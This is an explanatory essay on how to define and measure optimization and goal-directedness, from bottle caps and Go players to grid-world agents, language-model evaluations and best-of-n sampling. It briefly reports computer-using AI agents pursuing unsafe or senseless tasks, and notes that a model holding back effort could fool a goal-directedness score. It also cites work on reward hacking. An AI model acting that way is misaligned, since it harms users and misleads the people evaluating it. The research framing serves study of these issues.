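Forcing the switch to 1 makes the world better off than leaving it alone. Many definitions of optimization use a comparison like this, between what happens with a thing and what would happen without it. In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Daniel Filan argued against this type of definition. Under the definition he criticized, a system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective reaches much higher values than it would if the system didn't exist or did something random instead.

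Filan's counterexample, which he credits to Demski, is a lid on a bottle of water. The water would probably evaporate or spill if the lid were missing or had a hole in it, so the lid counts as an optimizer under this test. Yet Filan thinks the lid is only a rigid object, and whoever designed it did the optimizing.

Filan was worried that people might write programs that contain optimizers without realizing it. Suppose someone trains many neural networks and keeps the one that earns the most reward. That network might itself search for actions that score well on a different metric, which happened to correlate with reward during training. Filan wanted to detect this from the source code, before anyone runs the program. It therefore didn't help him to define an optimizer as something we can predict from its goal but not mechanically, since anyone with the code can compute the behaviour mechanically.

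### The liver and the bank balance

Filan doesn't find the lid a very compelling counterexample, because Yudkowsky also requires that mentioning a goal make the description of events shorter, and "a rigid object of this shape" is already short. But relying on this requirement makes Filan uneasy, since a system that pursues a goal badly, in complicated ways that its source code predicts, should surely still count as an optimizer.

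Filan's other example is his liver, which has no short description. Without it he would die and earn nothing, so his bank balance would be much lower. Given how the rest of his body works, it is also hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make him much richer. The liver therefore optimizes his bank balance when compared with its absence. Filan thinks it is more accurate to say that the liver detoxifies waste products, makes proteins and supplies chemicals for digestion.

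Filan suspects that a better definition would involve a system's internal workings. He counts gradient ascent, the uphill version of the method in Flint's program, as optimization because he can see that each step improves the objective a little. In a later review of the essay, he wrote that he still regarded agency as a mechanical fact about how a system works, but that to his knowledge nobody had found the definition he wanted. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* lists the bottle cap among its difficult cases.

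One commenter tried to repair the definition instead. People made the lid and evolution made the liver, so the commenter suggested that the comparison might identify things downstream of an optimizer. Filan replied that there would be no Holiday Inns without the Earth's crust, so by that reasoning the crust would be downstream of an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns. The commenter answered that the optimizer must also be one of the thing's causes, and no hotel chain made the crust.

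Another commenter pointed out that the liver affects the bank balance only through health, so it is better to call the liver an optimizer of health. But the liver affects health only through the blood, and if we continue like this, we could conclude that everything optimizes for exactly what it physically does. The commenter suggested penalizing goals that take long to describe, and noticed that the penalty would depend on who is describing them. A medical scientist can state the liver's chemical functions briefly, whereas most people would need to learn a lot first.

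### Four comparisons for one cap

Suppose an open bottle of water on a busy desk has a 50% chance of being knocked over each day, and ignore evaporation. Suppose also that one in a million random arrangements of the cap's plastic would seal the neck, and that 99% of typical caps keep the water in for a month.

| Comparison | Chance that the water stays in for 30 days | Is the cap an optimizer? |
|---|---|---|
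| No cap | 1 in a billion | Yes, with 30 bits |
| The cap's plastic, rearranged at random | 1 in a million | Yes, with 20 bits |
| A typical cap | 99 in 100 | Hardly, with 0.01 bits |
| The same cap on a bottle with a wider neck | 1 in a billion | No, because it no longer works |

Filan's definition mentions both absence and randomness. Over three days, comparing the bottle cap with either one gives a score of 3 bits. Over thirty days, the two scores differ by 10 bits, because a random lump of plastic is about a thousand times as likely to happen to seal the bottle as an open bottle is to go that long without being knocked over.

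Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use two similar comparisons to distinguish a disastrous AI agent from one that is merely imperfect. In the first, an agent does harm if the outcome is worse than if nobody had deployed it, but a robot that knocks over a vase does harm in this sense too. They therefore also compare the outcome with a course of events that is unrelated to what people want and has the simplest possible description, such as states drawn at random. The value of such a course is typically far lower than that of the world without the agent, since people have usually been improving their surroundings long before the agent arrives. If the world would be worth 100 without the agent and 0 at random, an agent that brings it to 90 has undone a tenth of the benefits. In the comparison with the agent's absence, people carry on with what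 they were doing, so the world is not at rest.

Comparing the cap with a typical cap gives the answer Filan wants, but mainly because most caps work. For the same reason, the friend who drove to the airport scored close to zero when nine in ten residents would have arrived in time. If half of all caps leaked, a sound one would score 1 bit, even though its internal structure would be the same.

Altair proposes a more general version in *Draft: The optimization toolbox*. His "counterfactual optimization" is the relative optimization of the actual run minus the average over a set of starting conditions. Over three days, water inside the bottle scores 3 bits and water outside scores 0. A capped bottle begins and ends with the water inside, so its relative optimization is zero. An open bottle loses 3 bits seven times in eight, an average loss of 2.6 bits. The capped bottle's counterfactual optimization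 is therefore 2.6 bits if the set contains only open bottles, 1.3 bits if half are open and half capped, and zero if all are capped. Altair thinks such measures let people discuss bottle caps as optimizers much more precisely, which is true provided everyone uses the same set of starting conditions.

A commenter on the draft thought this missed the point. They argued that a bottle cap isn't an optimizer because it stops keeping the water in when its environment changes. Only the wider neck in the table tests this. The other comparisons change the cap but not its circumstances, so a low chance of keeping the water in shows how much depends on the cap, which counts in its favour. With the wider neck, a low chance counts against the cap, because an optimizer would have found another way to keep the water in.

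*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds a definition of agency on this idea. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A thermostat isn't one either, because it would carry on as before if someone rebuilt the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the new heater would have made a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. By the same reasoning, a bottle cap isn't an agent, but the cap together with the company that designs it is one if the company would make wider caps for wider necks.

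This test also needs a comparison set, in this case a set of circumstances. One commenter on Filan's essay imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with its own manufacturing arms, which would stay on the bottle in many situations where an ordinary cap comes off. That seems right if the situations include saboteurs and strange bottles. If the bottle mostly sits in a locked cellar for years, an ordinary cap does better than a person who holds a thumb over the neck. For the Game of Life, Altair suggests listing the changes directly. He would take a pattern that keeps producing gliders, flip one cell of the board at a time, run each altered board for 1,000 steps and count the gliders. For continuous quantities, he doubts that a change in a particle's position is comparable with a change in its momentum.

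### A Go master behind the player

The comparison with absence can also exclude a real optimizer. Filan took his examples from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who attacked the principle that people are responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. In one such case, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist had put a chip in her brain that would have made her shoot if she had decided not to. The chip never activates, and she seems responsible although she couldn't have done otherwise.

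In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go well, thinking through possible moves and choosing those that make a win more likely. He doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he starts to play very badly or vanishes. Removing Filan, or rearranging his parts at random, would make his side more likely to win. He therefore doesn't count as optimizing to win under the comparison with absence, and may even seem to be optimizing to lose.

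Suppose Filan wins 60 per cent of such games and Shin would win 95 per cent. Filan's presence then changes the logarithm of the chance of winning by log₂ (0.60/0.95), or −0.66 bits. If instead nobody is standing behind him and random moves would win one game in a million, his presence adds 19.2 bits, though his moves are the same in both cases. Comparison with absence can therefore misclassify a bottle cap as an optimizer and also fail to identify a player who is one.

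Filan thinks that Flint's definition, which is based on whether a system reaches its target from many starting points, gives the right answer here, at least if the opponent is weaker. But the whole system of board, player and master also reaches a win from many positions, and Flint's definition doesn't determine which part of it is responsible. Removing one part at a time doesn't identify that part either, because the side still wins without Filan or without Shin, and loses only if both are gone. *Optimizer* warns of this possibility when it proposes locating an optimizer by changing one region of a system. Altair notes a similar case in nature, where the biosphere would fill in any one square mile of the Earth's surface if something destroyed it.

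A commenter was not convinced by the Go example. If Filan wanted his side to win by any means, he fell short by not letting Shin play. If he wanted to win by himself, or to have fun, he may have done that very well. This reasoning could give everybody the goal of doing exactly what they do, so the commenter would allow only goals with simple descriptions.

This works if Filan knows about Shin, but he doesn't, and the commenter admitted that mistaken agents are the difficulty. Suppose, for example, that a woman has spent her life in a room with a button. She likes paintings, and people outside have given her every reason to believe the button creates them, but it destroys them. If we judge by results, she wants to destroy paintings. We could instead consider all the worlds in which she might have received the same evidence, since in most of them the button probably does create paintings. But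 we would then have to weight those worlds, using either one set of probabilities for every agent or each agent's own beliefs, which we would first have to extract.

The same problem arises in work on harm, where it is called preemption. One cause produces a result that another would otherwise have produced. According to *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), the philosopher Bradley considers preemption a very serious problem for accounts of harm. Suppose Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, and a second thief would have taken them if she hadn't. Bob loses the clubs either way, yet Alice harms him. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) solves this by considering only the effect that runs directly from Alice to Bob, which means comparing what happened with a world where neither Alice nor the other thief takes the clubs.

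We can treat Shin in the same way, keeping him as inactive as he actually was. Then, without Filan, nobody makes any moves and Filan's side loses, so Filan gets the credit for winning. The bottle cap has no backup, so this correction doesn't change its score.

### A reference agent that does nothing

In *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame*, Bagiński replaces absence with a chosen reference agent as a "measuring stick" for the others. We put the reference agent in an environment, see how far up the ordering the environment gets, and compare how other agents do there. The reference agent may do nothing. If the environment sometimes reaches one state and sometimes another, the frequencies give a baseline for each moment in time.

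Comparing a system with its absence requires a boundary between agent and environment, and Bagiński doubts that evolution has one. It also requires a decision about when to measure. Suppose the reference is an open bottle, which has a one-in-two chance of still holding its water after one day and a one-in-1,024 chance after ten. A capped bottle then scores 1 bit on the first day and 10 on the tenth, although the cap has done nothing new. The daily scores average 5.5 bits and total 55.

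Without a baseline to convert ranks into bits, there are no numbers to average. Numbering the ranks 0, 1, 2 and so on seems to Bagiński an unjustified hack. One could judge an agent by the worst state along the way, which favours agents that prevent decline, or by the best, which favours agents that reach a peak once and then let things get worse. Requiring that no step make things worse would exclude agents that accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Altair commented that he never combines states in this way, because once we know how good the later state is, the earlier ones no longer matter. His approach still requires someone to decide which state is late enough to judge by.

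If bits measured from the reference agent are added up over time, the best agent is the one with the highest expected total. Bagiński points out that this is ordinary reward maximization, which makes him doubt how useful an ordering is by itself.

People often disagree about what the default is, so a reference agent that does nothing may not be a neutral choice. In *Counterfactual harm*, Alice doesn't harm Bob by failing to give him golf clubs, because she has no obligation to give them. If she did, the default would be giving him the clubs, and keeping them would count as harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* uses a default level of well-being instead of a default action, so someone has to decide how well off Bob should be.

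Some systems have no natural way to do nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) gives the example of an AI driving along a winding road. The method penalizes an AI for effects that wouldn't have occurred if it had stopped acting. But if the AI stopped acting, the car would crash, so the AI would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better baseline, but this is hard to define without referring to the task. Imagining that the AI did nothing from the start doesn't help either. As *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out, the AI may have taken over from a human when the car was already moving.

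Even "no steering" can mean either that the wheel returns to the centre or that it stays where it is. On a long, steady bend, a car with its wheel held still stays on the road, so a driver who gets round the bend scores almost no bits compared with that car. Compared with a car whose wheel is centred, the same driver scores 10 bits if that car gets round only once in a thousand attempts.

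## A program in a grid world that may or may not be pursuing a goal

An observer who can't take the driver out of the car can still compare explanations of the route. The driver may be heading for a destination, or may be following a rule that doesn't mention one, such as turning right at every closed road. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a calculation. It describes a system as an agent by stating what the system optimizes, and as a device by stating how it responds to each input.

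A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the shape of its path. The neural network that picks AlphaGo's moves is easier to describe as an agent, because "it tries to win" is much shorter than a list of the network's weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its descriptions as a device and as an agent are about the same length.

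### Agents against devices

The test system is a triangle that moves up, down, left or right around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent family contains one goal for each balloon. An agent takes one of the best moves towards its balloon at every step, except for a fixed proportion of errors. The observer averages over all error rates from 0 to 1.

A device's move depends only on its last move and what occupies the next cell in that direction. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) error-free rules. To allow for errors, the observer assumes a device has fixed probabilities for the four moves in each situation and averages over all possible values of those probabilities.

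Let M_g be the average probability that the agent family gives to the observed moves, and M_d the average probability that the device family gives them. If the observer starts out thinking that an agent and a device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | path) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The table lists minus the natural logarithm of each family's probability, so a lower number means a better prediction.

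| Path | Device family | Agent family | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | About 280 million to 1 for a device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | About 12 to 1 for a device |

The odds compare the two families only with each other. Guessing uniformly among the four moves would score 138.6 on the random path, better than either family. The formula still gives a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device, because the formula includes no third option.

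The odds also depend on how each family spreads its probability. Suppose the triangle is already moving right and makes 19 more moves to the right over open floor, each of which is the only best move towards the red balloon and a bad move towards the others. The agent family gives this path a probability of about 1/80 (1/4 for the goal times 1/20 from averaging over error rates). The device family gives it 1/1,540, so the odds are 19 to 1 for an agent, even though "keep going" describes the path perfectly well. The device family does worse because it also covers every way of mixing the four moves. If each device had one preferred move per situation and a single error rate, as agents do, the device family would give the path 1/80 too, and the odds would be even.

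### A larger family of agents or devices

On one test path, the triangle heads for one balloon and then changes course for another. The family of agents with a single goal predicts this path badly, with a score of 92.1 (lower is better). The device family scores 64.5, so the odds are about a trillion to one in favor of a device. Orseau and colleagues then let agents change goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) after t steps. The agent family's score improves to 30.3, and the odds become about 700 trillion to one in favor of an agent. When an agent keeps the same goal, allowing goal changes worsens the score only slightly, by at most ln (t + 1), or 4.6 after 100 steps.

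On another path, the triangle follows the walls. The calculation classifies it as a device, because turning right at each wall is a simple rule. One could also describe the triangle as wanting to avoid walls, but that was not among the four goals, so the result doesn't show how an agent with that goal would have compared with the device.

The device family can also grow, and its largest version contains every computer program, with a weight that halves for each extra bit of length. One of these programs takes any goal and computes what an agent with that goal would do, so the device family can reproduce any agent's behavior with the extra bits needed for this program. If the program is 500 bits long, and goals get the same weights in both families, the agent family can never lead by more than 500 bits, however long the path.

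One can reduce the weight of slow programs, which penalizes the imitation because planning takes a lot of computation. But the agent family isn't penalized for its planning, so almost everything may then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by lowering the weights of goals, for example by squaring them. They also allow weights that depend on the observer's background knowledge and computing power. An observer can then use the data to choose between the families, but only after somebody has chosen the weights.

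### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the device family with a uniform guess over actions. It measures how much better someone can predict a system's actions by assuming that the system pursues a certain goal. The goal is a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is.

A goal alone doesn't predict how competently a system will pursue it. So for every average utility the system could achieve, the method finds the most random behaviour that achieves it. In a single decision, this behaviour gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βU), where U is the average utility the action leads to. If β is 0, all actions are equally likely. A large positive β favours the best actions, and a negative β favours the worst.

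Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, uses the β that predicts the system's actual behaviour π best:

MEG(π) = max over β of the average of Σ [ln π_β(action) − ln (1/n)]

Here π_β(action) is the predicted probability of the action taken, n is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over all the decisions. The average is over what the system actually does. The result is in nats, which are units based on the natural logarithm. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

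In the simplest example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction also gives that move a probability of 0.8, which requires

e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 0.8

and therefore β = ln 2. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess has ln (1/2) = −0.69, so MEG is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits.

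The next table compares MEG with the average bits of optimization for the outcome, using a baseline in which a coin flip determines the mouse's direction.

| Chance of moving towards the cheese | MEG in bits | Average bits of optimization |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.2 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 |

A mouse that moves at random gets half a bit of optimization by luck but has no goal-directedness. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high on goal-directedness as one that always finds it, because we can use the cheese to predict its behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give the fleeing mouse a negative score instead.

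Multiplying all utilities by the same number leaves MEG unchanged, because β adjusts to compensate. A method with β fixed at 1 would predict the perfect mouse better if we wrote the utilities as 2 and −2, even though the mouse's behavior would be the same. MEG is zero for any goal that the system can't affect.

### A cliff, wind and easier goals

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 cells. The program starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. Wind pushes the program one extra cell upwards with probability 0.3. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for entering a cliff cell and −1 for entering any other cell.

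The researchers enlarged the goal from one cell to four and measured the best behaviour for each version. They first used the true goal, then used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour.

| Cells in the goal | MEG for the true goal, in nats | MEG for the best goal found, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
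| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

They explain that scores are lower with larger goals because more kinds of behaviour do well when the goal is easy, so doing well is weaker evidence of trying. This resembles the fall in bits of optimization when a target set grows. The score does rise slightly from three goal cells to four. The search finds a high score at every goal size because the program always heads for the nearest goal cells, and a goal of only those cells is harder to reach by accident. With one cell, the search found a lower score than the true goal's, which can happen because the search guarantees only a lower bound.

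In another experiment, the program replaced some of its best moves with random ones. As the random proportion rose from 0.1 to 0.6, MEG for the true goal fell from 2.4 to 0.04 nats, and MEG for the best goal found fell from 26.1 to 1.0 nats. Predictions based on the true goal probably fit these programs badly because they assign a lower probability to serious mistakes than to harmless ones, whereas random moves are as common beside the cliff as anywhere else.

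### Which actions and which goals to list

As with the driver's options, the uniform guess depends on what counts as one action. If we list walking right and running right separately but going left as one action, the mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.75 nats instead of 0.69. Similarly, a bottle cap whose only listed action is sealing the bottle scores zero, but if we also list leaking and the goal is to keep the water in, it scores 0.69 nats, the same as the mouse's original score.

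The range of possible goals must also be limited. MacDermott and colleagues note that any system without randomness gets the highest possible score if its goal can be to take exactly the actions it takes. They therefore let the observer choose which variables the goal may concern, such as the cell the program occupies, and leave out the actions themselves. If the observer doesn't think of the right variable, the program can get a low score even when it is strongly pursuing a goal.

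They also prove that if a system affects one variable only through another, it is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variable as towards the final one. This supports the commenter who preferred to call Filan's liver an optimizer of health, but the theorem doesn't determine where in the chain of effects to stop.

Another weakness is that MEG measures behaviour only in the situations the system actually meets. Two nearly identical programs can get very different scores if they make different first moves and so spend their time in different parts of the grid. Testing them in changed surroundings might separate their real goals from goals that merely fit their behaviour so far, but somebody would have to choose the changes.

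### Solutions that seem obvious

When the baseline is a uniform guess, every action that beats chance earns credit, whereas people hardly credit solutions that seem obvious to them. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky therefore distinguishes the amount of optimization in a solution from how impressive people find it. If each win by Deep Blue scores 20 bits against random moves, a hundred wins score 2,000 bits, but someone who understands the program may give credit only for writing it.

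A commenter on the essay imagined one landscape with a single hill and another with many. Finding the highest point seems harder among many hills, even if the landscapes are the same size and a random choice is equally likely to hit the highest point in each. Yudkowsky answered that this is a difference in effort, which depends on who is searching. For example, a very advanced mind might find chess pointless because a simple program like Deep Blue solves it.

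He extended the argument to checkers, for which researchers had recently written a program that plays provably correctly from the usual starting position. He wrote that the argument seemed to imply that playing checkers now requires no optimization, because one can solve it as deterministically as water runs downhill. He recommended a more complicated definition of impressiveness, separate from optimization power. A commenter replied that having a known solution doesn't mean that producing it took no optimization.

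The commenter is right if the baseline is random play, since the program still beats it by the same number of bits. If the baseline is a player who already has the program, the program's moves score zero. Both baselines can be useful, but a score against the second doesn't measure how hard checkers is for anyone else.

### What a language model could have done

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured each model against its own abilities. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. If R is the model's average result, R₀ the average result of random actions, and R_c the best average result that its abilities allow, then

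goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

A score of 0 means that the model does no better than random actions, and a score of 1 means that it makes full use of its abilities. In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks with heights between 5 and 10 cm. A tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm. Suppose a model builds a 16 cm tower but measures blocks well enough to reach 17 cm. It scores (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures less accurately and can reach at most 16 cm would score 1 for a tower of the same height.

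To find R_c, Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block. A model could measure as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10 per cent. They then simulated a builder that made the model's errors in estimating heights and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. They used similar simulations in three other tasks:

- In the task of cognitive effort, models knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.
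- In the planning task, models also had to build these towers. One action in five turned into a random one, and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes appeared in the replies.
- The combined task was the same, except that models had to measure the blocks first.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all since superseded. Most didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and may have fallen slightly short only in the two tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and remarked that it should probably take more readings, but built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

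The score differed from performance. No model did the planning task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on it because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect at building a tower when that was the whole task, but no better than the other models at the full planning task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still did less well than its abilities allowed.

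The shortfall might instead arise because models do worse in long conversations. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the Gemini models through the separate steps in one long conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organize the task themselves, so long conversations don't fully explain the shortfall.

More basically, a test of ability also measures effort. If the model in the example is careless in the measuring test too, we might estimate from its errors that it could reach only 16.5 cm. Its score would then rise from 0.5 to 0.67, although its tower is no taller. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks require less goal-directedness than long ones, and their results fit this assumption. But a model that held back equally in both would appear fully goal-directed. Models may also have other goals from training, such as keeping answers short, and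 the score counts pursuing these as a lack of goal-directedness.

Ignoring ability can mislead in the opposite direction. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested whether AI agents that operate a computer pursue a task even when it is unsafe or makes no sense. The agents showed this intention in 80.8 per cent of cases on average. Two small models rarely completed such tasks, but the study attributes this to their limited ability rather than better judgement.

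### A model's own map

A model can also fail because it represents its surroundings incorrectly. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through grids with sides of 7 to 15 cells, giving it the whole grid as text. They trained a small neural network to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity, then checked whether each move was the best one on that map.

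On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from a poor map and not from a lack of goal-directedness. But about 87 per cent of all moves were right on the real grid and 82.5 per cent on the reconstructed map, so the map accounts for the model's behaviour slightly less well overall. When the researchers judged moves against several likely positions for the model and its goal, the map accounted for the moves better than the real grid did, but random moves would probably meet this looser standard more often too.

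The 57.9 per cent also needs to be compared with how often a randomly chosen wrong move would suit the inaccurate map. In an open grid, two of the four moves often bring the model closer to its goal, so a wrong move could easily suit the map by luck. Changing the model's activity in one layer did not change its moves, so there is no firm evidence yet that the model uses the reconstructed map to choose them.

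Whether the model seems to be pursuing a goal also depends on which goal the observer has in mind. When Arghal and colleagues added a useless key to the grid, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves went towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned from games that keys are worth having. An observer who allows for this second goal can predict many of the moves that count as errors under the official goal alone.

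### Agency and reference frames

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of agency requires choices of this kind, which they collectively call a reference frame. They start from a common definition, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that each of these four properties depends on the frame.

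Abel and colleagues illustrate the choice of boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or of the surroundings. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program can include its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and the program's best behaviour can depend on which boundary is chosen. They acknowledge the objection that a different boundary simply picks out a different system, and rest their case on the other three properties as well.

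A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its action, whereas a wall falling under a wrecking ball does not. Tests for this difference use a causal model, so their results depend on which variables someone chooses to include, as *Discovering Agents* noted about its own test. In MacDermott and colleagues' mouse example, that test finds an agent if the model has separate variables for how the mouse and its surroundings work, but finds none if a model of the same mouse leaves those variables out.

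Any behaviour fits some goal. We can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, and that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Every behaviour is also optimal for a utility function that assigns zero to all outcomes. So we need some further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to decide which goals are meaningful.

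For adaptation, they consider a program that always responds to the same input with the same action. It adapts if any change of action counts as adaptation, since different inputs lead to different actions, but not if only a change in its rule for choosing actions counts.

These arguments are informal, and Abel and colleagues leave an exact definition of a frame and a proof for later. They show only that reasonable frames can disagree about some systems, not that all frames are equally good. For example, the utility function that gives every outcome zero has a MEG of zero for any behaviour, because it predicts behaviour no better than a uniform guess. The broken thermostat's goal predicts its behaviour, but so does the rule "always choose 20 degrees", which is why Orseau and colleagues compare goals with rules.

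If two observers consider the same goals and rules, and neither gives any of them more than 1,000 times the weight that the other does, their odds can differ by at most a factor of a million. So if one observer gives odds of 280 million to one that the circling triangle is a device, the other must give at least 280 to one. This limit doesn't apply if one observer leaves out a possibility, as when the first family of agents for the path towards two balloons had no way to change goals.

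## The best of many answers from a language model

Anyone can see what else a language model could have answered by asking it the same question again. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to one question, scores them all with a program and keeps the one that scores highest. The scorer is usually a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The natural baseline is the language model's own distribution, the probability of each answer on a single try. Even with this baseline fixed, two standard measures of optimization give different values for the best of 16 answers, about 4.9 bits and about 2.6 bits.

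### Two scores for the best of sixteen

Assume that the draws are independent and that no two answers get the same score. Let p be the baseline probability that a single draw scores at least as high as a given answer, so that Yudkowsky's formula gives the answer log₂ (1/p) bits. For a single draw, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, since one answer in ten is in the top tenth, and so on. The best of n answers has the smallest of n such numbers, and its average score in nats is the harmonic number

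Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

For n = 16 this is 3.38 nats, or 4.88 bits.

The KL divergence compares the whole distribution of selected answers with the baseline. It takes the logarithm of how many times more likely the selection makes each answer, and averages this over the answers selected. An answer that beats a fraction u of the baseline becomes n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, because the other n − 1 draws must all fall below it. The average works out as

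KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits.

| Answers drawn | Average bits by Yudkowsky's formula | KL divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 3.01 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 4.88 | 2.65 |
| 256 | 8.84 | 6.56 |

Part of the difference is luck, since a single answer averages 1.44 bits by Yudkowsky's formula without any selection, while the KL divergence is zero because the distribution hasn't changed. The measures also differ on very good answers. If one of the 16 answers is a one-in-a-million success, it scores 20 bits by Yudkowsky's formula. But keeping the best of 16 can't make any answer more than 16 times as likely, so no answer can contribute more than 4 bits to the average in the KL divergence. As n grows, the gap between the measures approaches about 2.3 bits, and doubling n adds about one bit to each.

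The KL divergence also doesn't depend on which answers are better. Keeping the worst of 16 answers gives the same 2.65 bits, while the average by Yudkowsky's formula drops to 0.09 bits. The order of the two distributions matters too. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives n − 1 − ln n for the divergence of the baseline from the selected answers, which is 17.6 bits for n = 16. This is much larger because the model often gives poor answers that are almost never selected.

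The assumption about ties is usually harmless for long answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar assumption when it treats answers ranked by score as spread evenly between 0 and 1. The assumption fails when the model has few answers to choose from. If the model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability and "yes" scores higher, the best of 16 is almost certainly "yes", and both measures give about 1 bit. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives an upper limit on the KL divergence that accounts for this. The limit is the average of ln [(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε], where ε is the baseline probability of the selected answer. With ε = 1/2 and n = 16, it is just under 1 bit.

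### Training on the best answers

An answer that is a rare success for one model can be ordinary for a later version of it. Suppose a developer trains the model on its best-of-16 answers until it gives such answers on the first try. If the training reproduces their distribution exactly, the new model's answers still average 4.88 bits when measured against the old model. Measured against the new model, they average 1.44 bits, as any single draw does, and the KL divergence falls from 2.65 bits to zero.

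If the developer then draws 16 answers from the new model and keeps the best, the result is equivalent to the best of 256 from the old model. But the scores of the two rounds don't add up to the score for 256. Measured by KL divergence, each round scores 2.65 bits, for a total of 5.3, while the whole process scores 6.56. By Yudkowsky's formula, the two rounds total 9.75 bits, while the whole process scores 8.84. Each round here has its own baseline and target, unlike the OSIRIS-REx burns, whose contributions did add up.

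### Working back to the number of answers

A commenter in an online discussion of Yudkowsky's measure proposed reversing the calculation. Given the quality of an observed choice, one asks how many random options the chooser would have needed to look through. If a fraction p of the baseline is at least as good as the choice, the likelihood of N options is proportional to

N × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹

The most likely value of N is 1/ln(1/(1 − p)), which is close to 1/p when p is small. For an answer in the top thousandth, N is about 1,000, and log₂ 1,000 is 9.97 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's score.

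One answer also reveals little about N, since every value between about 38 and 4,900 has at least a tenth of the likelihood of 1,000. Observing more choices narrows this range and stops luck from counting as optimization. If each choice is just a single draw from the baseline, the estimate of N approaches 1 as choices accumulate, which corresponds to 0 bits instead of 1.44. N doesn't have to be a whole number, and a value below 1 suggests that the chooser tends to avoid good answers.

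N is the size of an equivalent search, however the answer was actually found. If a poet writes a line better than 99.9 per cent of the model's attempts, the estimate is the same as for someone who drew 1,000 lines from the model and kept the best.

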